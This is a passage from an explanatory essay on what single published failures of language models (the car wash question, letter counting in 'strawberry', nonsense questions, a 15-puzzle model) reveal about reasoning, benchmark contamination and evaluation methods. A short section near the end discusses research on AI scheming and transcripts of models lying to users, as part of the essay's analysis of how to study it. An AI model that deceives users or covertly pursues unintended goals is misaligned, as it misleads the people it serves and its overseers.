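The car wash question could be any of these, but the evidence mostly points to a misleading pattern. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) uses the term "salience bias" for the pull of the stated distance. When Li and colleagues hid, neutralized or contradicted the distance, all seven models they measured moved toward "drive". Hay also observed that the models that failed were typically small or had reasoning switched off. This counts against a missing fact as the cause, since writing out more steps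 can't give a model a fact it never learned.

If this is right, the best-known gotcha question fits the third premise poorly. The training data probably contain a lot of text that resembles the question, and the problem is that most of this text recommends walking.

### A small model with known training data

For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) made all the training data himself, so he did not have to guess what it contained. He used the 15 puzzle, in which a player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

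Bhatia first invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a period. A "sentence" in this language begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board. Each token after that names the tile that slides into the empty square, and the period marks the end of the solution. Bhatia then generated a million random boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and wrote the solutions as sentences. He trained a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, only on these sentences. To have the model play, he gave it a starting board and had it repeatedly predict the next token, taking the most probable one as its move.

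Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. After training, it solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, its moves exactly matched the algorithm's. It solved two more by a different route and failed on the remaining two. It could not have memorized these solutions, since the test boards were new. A million boards are about 0.00001% of the more than ten trillion possible ones.

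Bhatia next tried a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the period. Its first wrong moves had a probability of more than 97%, so no other move was nearly as likely.

The model fails on easy boards because they are rare among random ones. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards may well have had none that close. Bhatia notes that human learners, by contrast, master the easy boards first.

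The nearly solved board was partly familiar to the model. Every solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had made the correct last move in each of the 2,998 tests it passed. But it had probably never seen the nearly solved board at the start of a sentence. The failure is therefore an example of a missing combination, and an unusually clear one, because the experimenter knows how he produced every line of the training data.

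The result supports both sides of the dispute. A benchmark of 3,000 random boards has only about a 0.1% chance of including any board within 20 moves of the solution, so it would almost certainly miss this weakness, while a critic who asked the simplest question would find it at once. People who want help finishing a nearly solved puzzle would run into it constantly, whatever the model's average score. But the failure doesn't show that the successes came from stored answers. The model had learned a procedure that works on almost all of ten trillion boards and fails on a few. Such a procedure doesn't clearly fit either of the argument's two categories, stored patterns and reasoning.

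The model is small, with one task and no reasoning mode, and adding some easy boards to the million in its training data would probably fix the problem. The experiment shows that a model can have such gaps despite near-perfect scores, but not how common they are in commercial models trained on much more varied text.

### Problems with applying the argument

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, because developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data. That data can include licensed material and text written by other models as well as public web pages, so someone who searches the web for a question and finds nothing has learned little about what a developer collected. Levesque's crocodile question was published in 2013, so a current model may have been trained on both the question and the discussion of it. Even with full access to the data, a tester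 would have to decide what counts as a close match. For example, a forum thread about whether to walk to a gas station around the corner may or may not be close enough to the car wash question.

People also fail unfamiliar trick questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, made a similar point about attempts to get a wrong answer out of a model: "You can make a person do that." If one such mistake proved that a model cannot reason, it would prove the same about people. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, gives the usual reply in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He doesn't want an artificial general intelligence that forgets to carry the one in basic arithmetic because humans sometimes do. That is a reasonable demand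 for reliability, but it doesn't show that a model that makes such mistakes cannot reason, since a person who forgets to carry the one can still do arithmetic.

A pass also becomes harder to interpret once a question is famous. Danilevsky said that the car wash question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". She also explained that models don't learn from individual corrections and need another round of training. If an unchanged model fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday, the likely causes are sampling or different settings. If a later version passes, it may reason better, it may have learned the published answer, or its developer may have trained it on similar questions. Sotala anticipated this and wrote that later successes on his exact tasks would not change his mind at all.

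That makes his published tasks useless as evidence of progress, though new ones of the same kind would still be informative. A tester can keep the structure of the car wash question and change the errand, the object and the wording. If the later version of the model handles the new questions as well as the original, a memorized answer is an unlikely explanation. The model may still have learned only the general form of the trick, which is useful but less impressive than noticing unstated requirements everywhere.

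Results in mathematics also count against the broadest form of the argument, that models can only return what is in their training data. In September 2026, *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians were still working through the proof, which they found very hard to follow. The training data could not have contained a solution that nobody had found. The data did contain a great deal of mathematics, and the agents may have relied on known methods, as human mathematicians do.

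The car wash failures remain real, because a system can combine known methods into a new proof and still follow a misleading cue in an everyday question. But anyone who concludes from those failures that such systems are incapable of novel reasoning now has to explain the proof, so Sotala's doubt about "any kind of novel reasoning" is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

### Contamination and private benchmarks

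The second premise, that benchmark questions resemble the training data, is strongest when the training data contains the questions themselves. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the evidence for such contamination. One earlier analysis found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another, GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the software test described earlier, partly because scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the projects the tasks came from.

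If contamination were the main reason benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models, benchmarks with private questions should stay useful longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues tested this on 60 text benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the estimated uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, e^(−R²), is close to 1 when the top models are too close together to tell apart and close to 0 when they are clearly separated.

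To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, which count as 100, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%. The uncertainty of the gap is about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, above the 0.7 that they treat as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 82% instead, the index would fall to about 0.01.

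By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, with no statistically meaningful difference. The two groups were similar in age, so age doesn't explain this result. Across all the benchmarks, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated.

This evidence is limited because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the exact 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%, so keeping questions private could still help a lot. The study also measured saturation at a single point in time, which is only indirect evidence of how fast benchmarks saturate. And because the index compares models with each other, it might not show that scores were inflated if all the top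 models had seen the questions.

Still, the result counts against the idea that secrecy alone keeps a benchmark useful. Models may have become good at the tasks, in which case saturation is a sign of progress. Developers may also have trained models for a familiar type of question without seeing the private ones. Akhtar and colleagues consider such repeated optimization a plausible cause of saturation, although their data can't establish it. If it is the cause, practice on similar questions matters more than copied answers, and keeping the test questions private does little to prevent such practice.

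A more direct way to check whether a high score comes from contamination is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty and compare the results. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had seen the old ones. If the score is similar, memorized answers are unlikely to explain it, but training on that type of question still might.

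## Published single-question failures and what became of them

People have followed up the best-known published failures of language models by putting the same questions to the same model with different prompts, and later to newer models. The record begins in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI let a limited number of outsiders use GPT-3.

### Kevin Lacker's nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020) tested how human GPT-3 seemed in conversation. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes. Lacker guessed that some web page in the training data mentioned this, so he tried comparisons too mundane for anyone to have written down, and GPT-3 answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. When he asked questions that no normal person would ask, it answered that his foot had two eyes and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

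Lacker concluded that GPT-3 had trouble saying that a question was nonsense, so a judge trying to tell a machine from a person in a Turing test should ask some nonsense questions. He also warned that GPT-3's behavior could change drastically with the prompt. His prompt began with OpenAI's standard set of five sample questions, all sensible and all answered confidently. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and a confident answer to a nonsense question fitted the pattern.

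Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with an early version of the "yo be real" prompt described above. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version. With that prompt, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

Those totals overstate how well the prompt worked. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the examples that began with "How" were nonsense. The tester added two sensible "how" questions to the prompt, asked again and counted the second answer. The tester also turned some of the nonsense examples into eight sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Where do people learn to play piano?", which resembled an example about rocks learning the piano. The totals exclude all eight, as well as five easier questions that GPT-3 accepted. GPT-3 was evidently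 better at recognizing nonsense than Lacker's transcript suggested, but it relied partly on how closely a question's wording resembled the examples.

### Marcus and Davis's unfinished stories

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a test of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. They gave it the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person who can't smell anything because of a bad cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. GPT-3 added "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes their verdict that "you can never really trust what it says" in *My Bet* (2022).

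Their method was more open than most because they published all of their roughly 150 examples, including the successes. Marcus explained in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to Alexander, that OpenAI had never given them access, so they had borrowed someone else's to run the examples.

In June 2022 Alexander gave six of the stories that GPT-3 had failed to a newer version of the model and scored it 4.5 out of 6. In the new answers, the drinker took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, and the table's legs came off instead of the door being sawn up. Davis then reran the full set and found a much smaller improvement. The new version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some earlier ones, but it also failed some questions that the old one had passed. Davis pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed this because he had retested only the failures.

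This flaw can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an unchanged model has a 50% chance of getting each of 150 questions right on any run. It will fail about 75 of them in the first round. If a tester reruns only those 75, the model will get about half of them right and seem to have fixed about half its failures. But it would also now fail about half of the questions it passed the first time. GPT-3 did improve, as Marcus accepted, but retesting only old failures exaggerates the improvement.

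It is also not always clear what counts as a failure. One prompt describes a defense lawyer whose suit pants are stained but who owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and it ends with "You decide that you should wear". GPT-3's completion had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, and Marcus and Davis counted this as a failure of social reasoning. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of language models, gave the same text to 15 of its workers. By its count, seven had the lawyer wear pants, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the choice.

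Surge AI also used prompts from a list that Marcus had written for GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. One was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and Marcus expected the answer "English". Only two of the five answers that Surge AI published named English. In another prompt, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home. Five of ten people wrote that the keys were now somewhere other than the pub.

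Surge AI declared GPT-3 the winner every time, but its data can't support that. The company wrote that it gave each prompt to 15 workers, but it printed only five answers for Trenton and ten for the keys. Even for the lawyer, where six of 15 workers chose the bathing suit, the 95% interval for the share of people who would choose it is about 16% to 68%. A matching answer also doesn't mean that GPT-3 arrived at it in the same way. Several of the workers were clearly joking, but GPT-3's story doesn't indicate whether it was meant as a joke.

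The comparison does show that the answer key was wrong for these prompts. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so a tester who wants one particular answer has to ask a question that calls for it. When Alexander reworded the Trenton prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered "English". But some responses would still be wrong under a better answer key. In the response to the dining table prompt, which Surge AI did not test, the door is sawn in half, and that would not widen the doorway in any kind of story.

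### Hofstadter's questions in The Economist

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (June 2022), the cognitive scientist described nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. They asked for the date of the Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also told them that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He reasoned that it produced random babble because its training data had nothing on such subjects, and that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose.

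The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, put two of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 again. With a plain prompt, it invented answers much as before, this time saying that the bridge had crossed Egypt in 1978. Sejnowski then added a sentence to the prompt saying that GPT-3 would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 rejected both questions and still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona. He concluded that the original answers might reflect Hofstadter's prompting more than GPT-3 itself. But when Sejnowski used a prompt that also asked for explanations, GPT-3 called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants vary in size.

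A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post that made a similar case, objected that much of the result comes from warning the model in the prompt that some questions will be nonsense. Such questions are rare in ordinary text. The commenter guessed that, before the model reads a question, the probability that it is nonsense might be about 1 in 10,000 without the warning and about 1 in 3 with it.

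Recognizing nonsense is much harder without a warning, and GPT-3 had failed that harder test. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader needs odds of 4 to 1. Without a warning, a reader might start from a chance of 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the wording must then be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a warning raises the starting chance to 1 in 3, the factor needed is only 8, which a crude clue might supply, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence.

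ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and another commenter reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without any special prompt. By then the examples had been public for nearly six months. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had already raised the suspicion that OpenAI was paying people to correct published failures one at a time. It also reported that GPT-3 gave four contradictory answers when asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, so some apparent corrections may have been chance.

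One of Hofstadter's questions may not have been nonsense. He asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and a commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker once walked through the tunnel under it in about 11 hours.

Hofstadter ended his article by admitting that his record of predicting the future "isn't particularly impressive". A year later, he had changed his view of the technology (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*).

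### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 a spelling question became the standard example. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", most models answered two instead of three, and they sometimes repeated the wrong answer after being corrected. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reprints an exchange from Inc. magazine in which the user spelled out the word and counted three. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting the word but that there were "still just two".

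The usual explanation is that models receive tokens, not letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives each as a number. Nothing about the number for "berry" indicates that the token contains two r's. The model has to learn this from other text, and do so repeatedly, because a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark can change the split. The paper's short list of variants of "strawberry" uses 22 different tokens.

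Splitting words into tokens makes counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. In "strawberry", "str" has one, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, for a total of three. A model has a finite vocabulary of tokens, so it could in principle store the letter counts for each token and add them up. A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the counts, that it fails to add them, or that something interferes before it answers.

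There is evidence that letter-counting errors have more than one cause. Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same data, but gave one of them the spelling of each token along with its usual number. Accuracy on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Since the versions differed only in this respect, missing spelling information must cause some of the errors. But the version with spellings still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong.

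*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involve letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main problem is counting, not tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of several small open-weight models that had to give a count without writing out any steps. The models did little better than guessing between one, two and three. Yet simple classifiers trained on that activity could often identify the right count in the early and middle layers. Parts of the last layers then lowered the probability of that count. These models had some of the competence, in the earlier sense of the word, but their answers didn't show it.

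For a related test in *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models count the characters in a word. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Longer words usually have more tokens, so length may explain part of this decline. A better comparison is between English words and random strings of the same length, which are split into smaller tokens that each hide fewer letters. Across all the tasks and settings, 25 of 197 such comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random text was easier in 23 of those 25. How text is split into tokens therefore seems to matter, but it made no clear difference in most of the comparisons.

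Users found a workaround early on. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking a model to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. GPT-4 answered three when prompted this way. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, answered the original question correctly without this help, but took about 22 seconds.

The failure lasted longer in ordinary use. In December 2025, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still answered two, while six other chatbots answered three. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could answer the question "at long last". But according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many Rs* (2026), when users changed the word to "cranberry", ChatGPT repeatedly found one r instead of three, so whatever fixed "strawberry"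 had not fixed letter counting in general. 9to5Google reported suspicions that OpenAI had hardcoded the answer for "strawberry". Nobody outside the company could confirm this, and extra training on the famous question might have had the same effect.

### The exchange between Alexander and Marcus

Alexander and Marcus had argued about this kind of repair in June 2022. Alexander described a cycle that begins when somebody releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence, whereas the AI only matches patterns. Within months or years, somebody builds a bigger pattern-matcher that does the tasks. The critics then make the same argument about slightly less trivial tasks.

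Alexander's main evidence was a list of prompts Marcus had written for GPT-2 in January 2020. GPT-2 had answered that two trophies on a table plus another made five, and Marcus took such errors as a sign that researchers should consider investing in different approaches. Alexander gave nine of the prompts to the 2022 version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He also tried a similar example of his own for each, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added the right answers. He didn't claim to have proved Marcus wrong. He wrote that GPT-3 might still lack some essential kind of intelligence, but that none of the published failures had shown what it was.

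Marcus replied that he and Davis had offered their questions as samples of general problems, such as physical and social reasoning or keeping track of objects. He agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. In his view, though, newer models had more text to match patterns against but still had no model of the world, so they remained easy to break. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many new failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4.

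Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. In a second essay, he noted that GPT-3 was roughly a hundred times as large as GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes, so he didn't see how its remaining mistakes could show that a still larger model would fall short of human reasoning. He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that young children reason less well than adults, but nobody thinks they are missing a part of the brain.

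Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had claimed to have evidence, not proof. Developers had given scaling a bigger budget than almost any other scientific project, and he thought its failures were a reason to try something else as well. He put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He put the probability that it needs symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of rules and stored statements used in older AI programs, at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. He also promised to post a video admitting his mistake if a future GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could read whole novels, watch movies and answer subtle questions about the characters.

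After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of the exchange gave it the 15 prompts that Alexander had used, nine from the GPT-2 list and six from the GPT-3 article, and it got them all right. The reader had first asked for short, concise answers, which may have steered it away from inventing stories. The prompts had also been public for years, though GPT-4 did just as well on a couple that the reader had reworded. Like Alexander's test, this one used only prompts that earlier models had failed, so it could not detect whether GPT-4 had become worse at anything they could do.

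Newer models solved the published examples, as Alexander predicted. Marcus was also right that people would keep finding new questions that models failed, such as the strawberry and car wash questions. The two predictions never conflicted, because they were about different questions.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about why models fail and whether the existing approach can overcome those failures. The published examples can't settle the disagreement, because developers may have trained newer models on them. Developers have also added reasoning modes and made many other changes besides increasing size, so nobody has built the model Marcus described, a GPT-3 that differed only in size. Alexander's predictions about paradigm shifts apply to the first system that most people agree is generally intelligent, and there is no such agreement yet.

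The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the habit of moving on to new questions. He regards the Marcus and Davis examples as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and scientists don't normally keep to one test of a hypothesis forever. He treats the best way to build better AI as a separate, engineering question. On this view, a strange mistake can be good evidence that a model differs from the human mind without showing much about what its successors will be able to do. Surge AI's results complicate even the inference about the human mind, since people sometimes gave the answers that were supposed to set GPT-3 apart.

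### The bet on image models

The 2022 argument also led to a bet. Alexander had predicted that image generators would soon learn to combine the parts of a complicated scene correctly. A reader called Vitor thought this would require a real understanding of the world. One of their five test prompts was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Early models tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 1, 2025, a model making ten images per prompt got every detail right in at least one of the ten for three of the five prompts. Gwern agreed to judge any dispute.

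*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account of the outcome, gives these results:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

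Alexander had already declared victory in September 2022, when he counted three passes for Imagen. Surge AI's evaluators counted one. They judged that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and that a basketball meant to be red was closer to orange.

The terms were generous to the models because they allowed ten images per prompt, the equivalent of pass@10. A model that drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of at least one success in ten images. It would then have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough for Alexander to win. GPT-4o eventually drew all five scenes correctly on the first try.

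In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his post's implication that AI had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and suggested that the bet's five prompts might have been in the training data. But GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene he had made up, with a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball on top, which is some evidence against memorization.

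Alexander also reported a failure on a crowded scene, so the facts were hardly in dispute, but they are hard to interpret. A model that gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get a three-detail scene entirely right about 73% of the time and a ten-detail scene only about 35%. Failures on crowded scenes could therefore come from a small, steady error rate on each detail or from an inability to combine parts. Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction would be easier to score if he had said how many attempts a tester may make.

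### Anecdotes about deception

Researchers who study whether AI systems deceive people have had a similar argument. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. They argued that the ape researchers had been too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test. They warned that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

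In the best-known ape anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some signs, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her teachers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. To find out, a researcher would need a record of all her pairs of signs, including the ones that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, the chimpanzee mentioned earlier, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

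When a transcript shows a model lying to its user, the model may have been pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have been playing a part that the prompt suggested. A single confirmed case of dangerous behavior is worth publishing and investigating, however rare the behavior is. But scheming is a claim about why the model lied, and to test it researchers have to change the prompt, the goal or the opportunity and see whether the lying stops.

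Marcus wrote that the most he and Davis could get from their borrowed access was "a pretty good hunch", which is a fair description of what a published failure can provide. It shows that the failure happened, and it can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, as the strawberry question did for tokens. Researchers still disagree about the cause of that one mistake after years of experiments. A published failure can't show how often models fail or how the next model will do.

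## Controlled experiments that grew out of single questions

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin put the car wash question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. According to Jo, the post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Most gotcha questions get no further testing, but several people ran experiments on this one, first repeating the question and then changing one fact in it at a time.

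### Opper's retest of 53 models

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single service, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". He then ran every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times, 15 were right one to eight times, and 33 were never right.

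One run per model was enough to estimate the group's success rate, but it was a poor guide to how any individual model would do. The overall rate hardly changed, from 21% on the single runs to 20% (106 of 530) on the repeats. But several models' first results didn't match their repeats. Perplexity's Sonar passed its first run, then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed its first and passed six of the next ten.

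By the arithmetic given earlier, even ten wrong answers in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Wunderlich wrote of the 33 models that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", but ten runs of one prompt cannot show that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the 33, and Jo later got the right answer from it in 20 out of 20 runs by adding instructions to the prompt.

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. To check, Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% answered "drive", which was lower than Wunderlich had expected and about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. The two figures measure different things, though. GPT-5 was asked repeatedly and its answer varied across runs, while each person answered only once, so the survey doesn't show how consistent people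 are.

Some readers took the 28.5% who chose "walk" as a sign that the question is ambiguous. A person might think that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker is asking whether such a short drive is worth the trouble. Others suspected careless clicking. For that to explain the whole result, 57% of the participants would have had to click at random, assuming everyone else chose "drive". The poll can't distinguish people who read the question differently from people who answered too fast.

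The models' stated reasons give only limited support to the claim that the question is ambiguous. Nearly all the wrong answers cited the short distance, saving fuel and the environment. But Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense if the car is already there. Some people suggested that a model should ask what the trip is for, but Chris Hay of IBM thought this "would get annoying really quickly". A tester can deal with ambiguity more directly by having people judge the questions first and discarding any they disagree on.

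### "Drive" for the wrong reason

Sonar's one correct answer relied on the odd argument that walking 50 meters pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Its answers in the ten later runs made much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. A scorer who looks only at the final word would count the first answer as a pass.

Li and colleagues were concerned about a version of this problem that is harder to spot. A model may have learned that driving is the safe answer to questions about walking or driving, and so get the car wash question right every time without taking the car into account. To detect this, they change the errand. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car there, so for a short distance the sensible answer is to walk. Only a model that answered "drive" because of the car should now switch.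 The two versions form a minimal pair, like the Winograd schemas described earlier.

Li and colleagues call their measure selectivity. It is the rate at which a model chooses the constrained action (here, driving) when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it chooses the same action when the constraint does not apply:

S = P(drive | car needed) − P(drive | car not needed)

Suppose one model answers "drive" in 95% of runs, whatever the errand. Its accuracy on the original question is 95%, but its selectivity is zero. Another model answers "drive" in 80% of runs when the car needs washing and in 10% when the speaker wants a gift card. Its accuracy on the original question is lower, but its selectivity is 70 percentage points. Across both versions, the first model is right 50% of the time on average and the second 85%.

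A test that contains only questions like the original overstates a model's accuracy whenever the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. The overstatement is half the difference between those two rates. The first model applied absent constraints 95% of the time and missed real ones 5% of the time, so the test overstates its accuracy by 45 points, giving 95% instead of 50%.

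### What happens when the distance changes

Li and colleagues also varied the distance, using seven open-weight models. They put "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. This involves no sampling, so the result is the same every time. Their score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". Zero means the options are equally likely, and 2.3 means "walk" is ten times as likely.

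They calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. A sensible model should prefer walking to a nearby coffee shop and driving to a distant one, but distance should make no difference for the car wash.

Distance made almost as much difference for the car wash as for coffee. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance along similarly shaped curves, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount. Qwen3-32B, for example, first preferred driving at 5 kilometers for coffee and at 2 kilometers for the car wash. At 1 kilometer, it still preferred walking to the car wash, which would leave the car behind. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters, the distance in the test question.

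The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving at every distance. Its coffee results suggest that it got the question right mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place, rather than because it understood the problem. Even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, it gave "walk" only about two and a half times the probability of "drive". Changing the errand to a car wash moved its score toward driving by about 2.5, hardly more than the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which failed.

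These scores describe a model's immediate leaning, before it writes any reasoning, and its final answer may differ. In Opper's test, where models also had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten runs. Li and colleagues make claims only about how the answer depends on the question, not about the computation inside the models.

An influence that only shifts the score can still be large enough to produce the right answer every time. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose the shop that could provide it at every price. A model with an influence that large would answer all of these questions correctly, but a more attractive wrong option might still make it fail.

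### Which requirements models miss

The car wash question tests only one requirement, so it is limited evidence about common sense in general. To find out how far the failure extends, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each main scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a low price or a short distance, with one of five types of unstated requirement. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times.

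On the 142 main questions in which a requirement applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The errors were concentrated in questions where an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Accuracy there was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other four types:

| Unstated requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The object must be there | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
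| A step or time window matters | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | Tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| The method must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |

The car wash failure is fairly typical of questions about where an object has to be, though models' scores on these questions range widely, from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It makes models look worse than they are at handling unstated requirements in general. Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger, from 84% with the weakest cue to 70% with the strongest, on 19 scenarios that came in three versions.

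HOB also included versions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them, which suggested that some were choosing the cautious action by default. But these versions differed from the originals by ten words on average, so other changes in the text might have caused the drop. Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions differ in length by 0.25 words on average. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses what people consider the right choice, because the couch is too heavy to carry and the lamp isn't.

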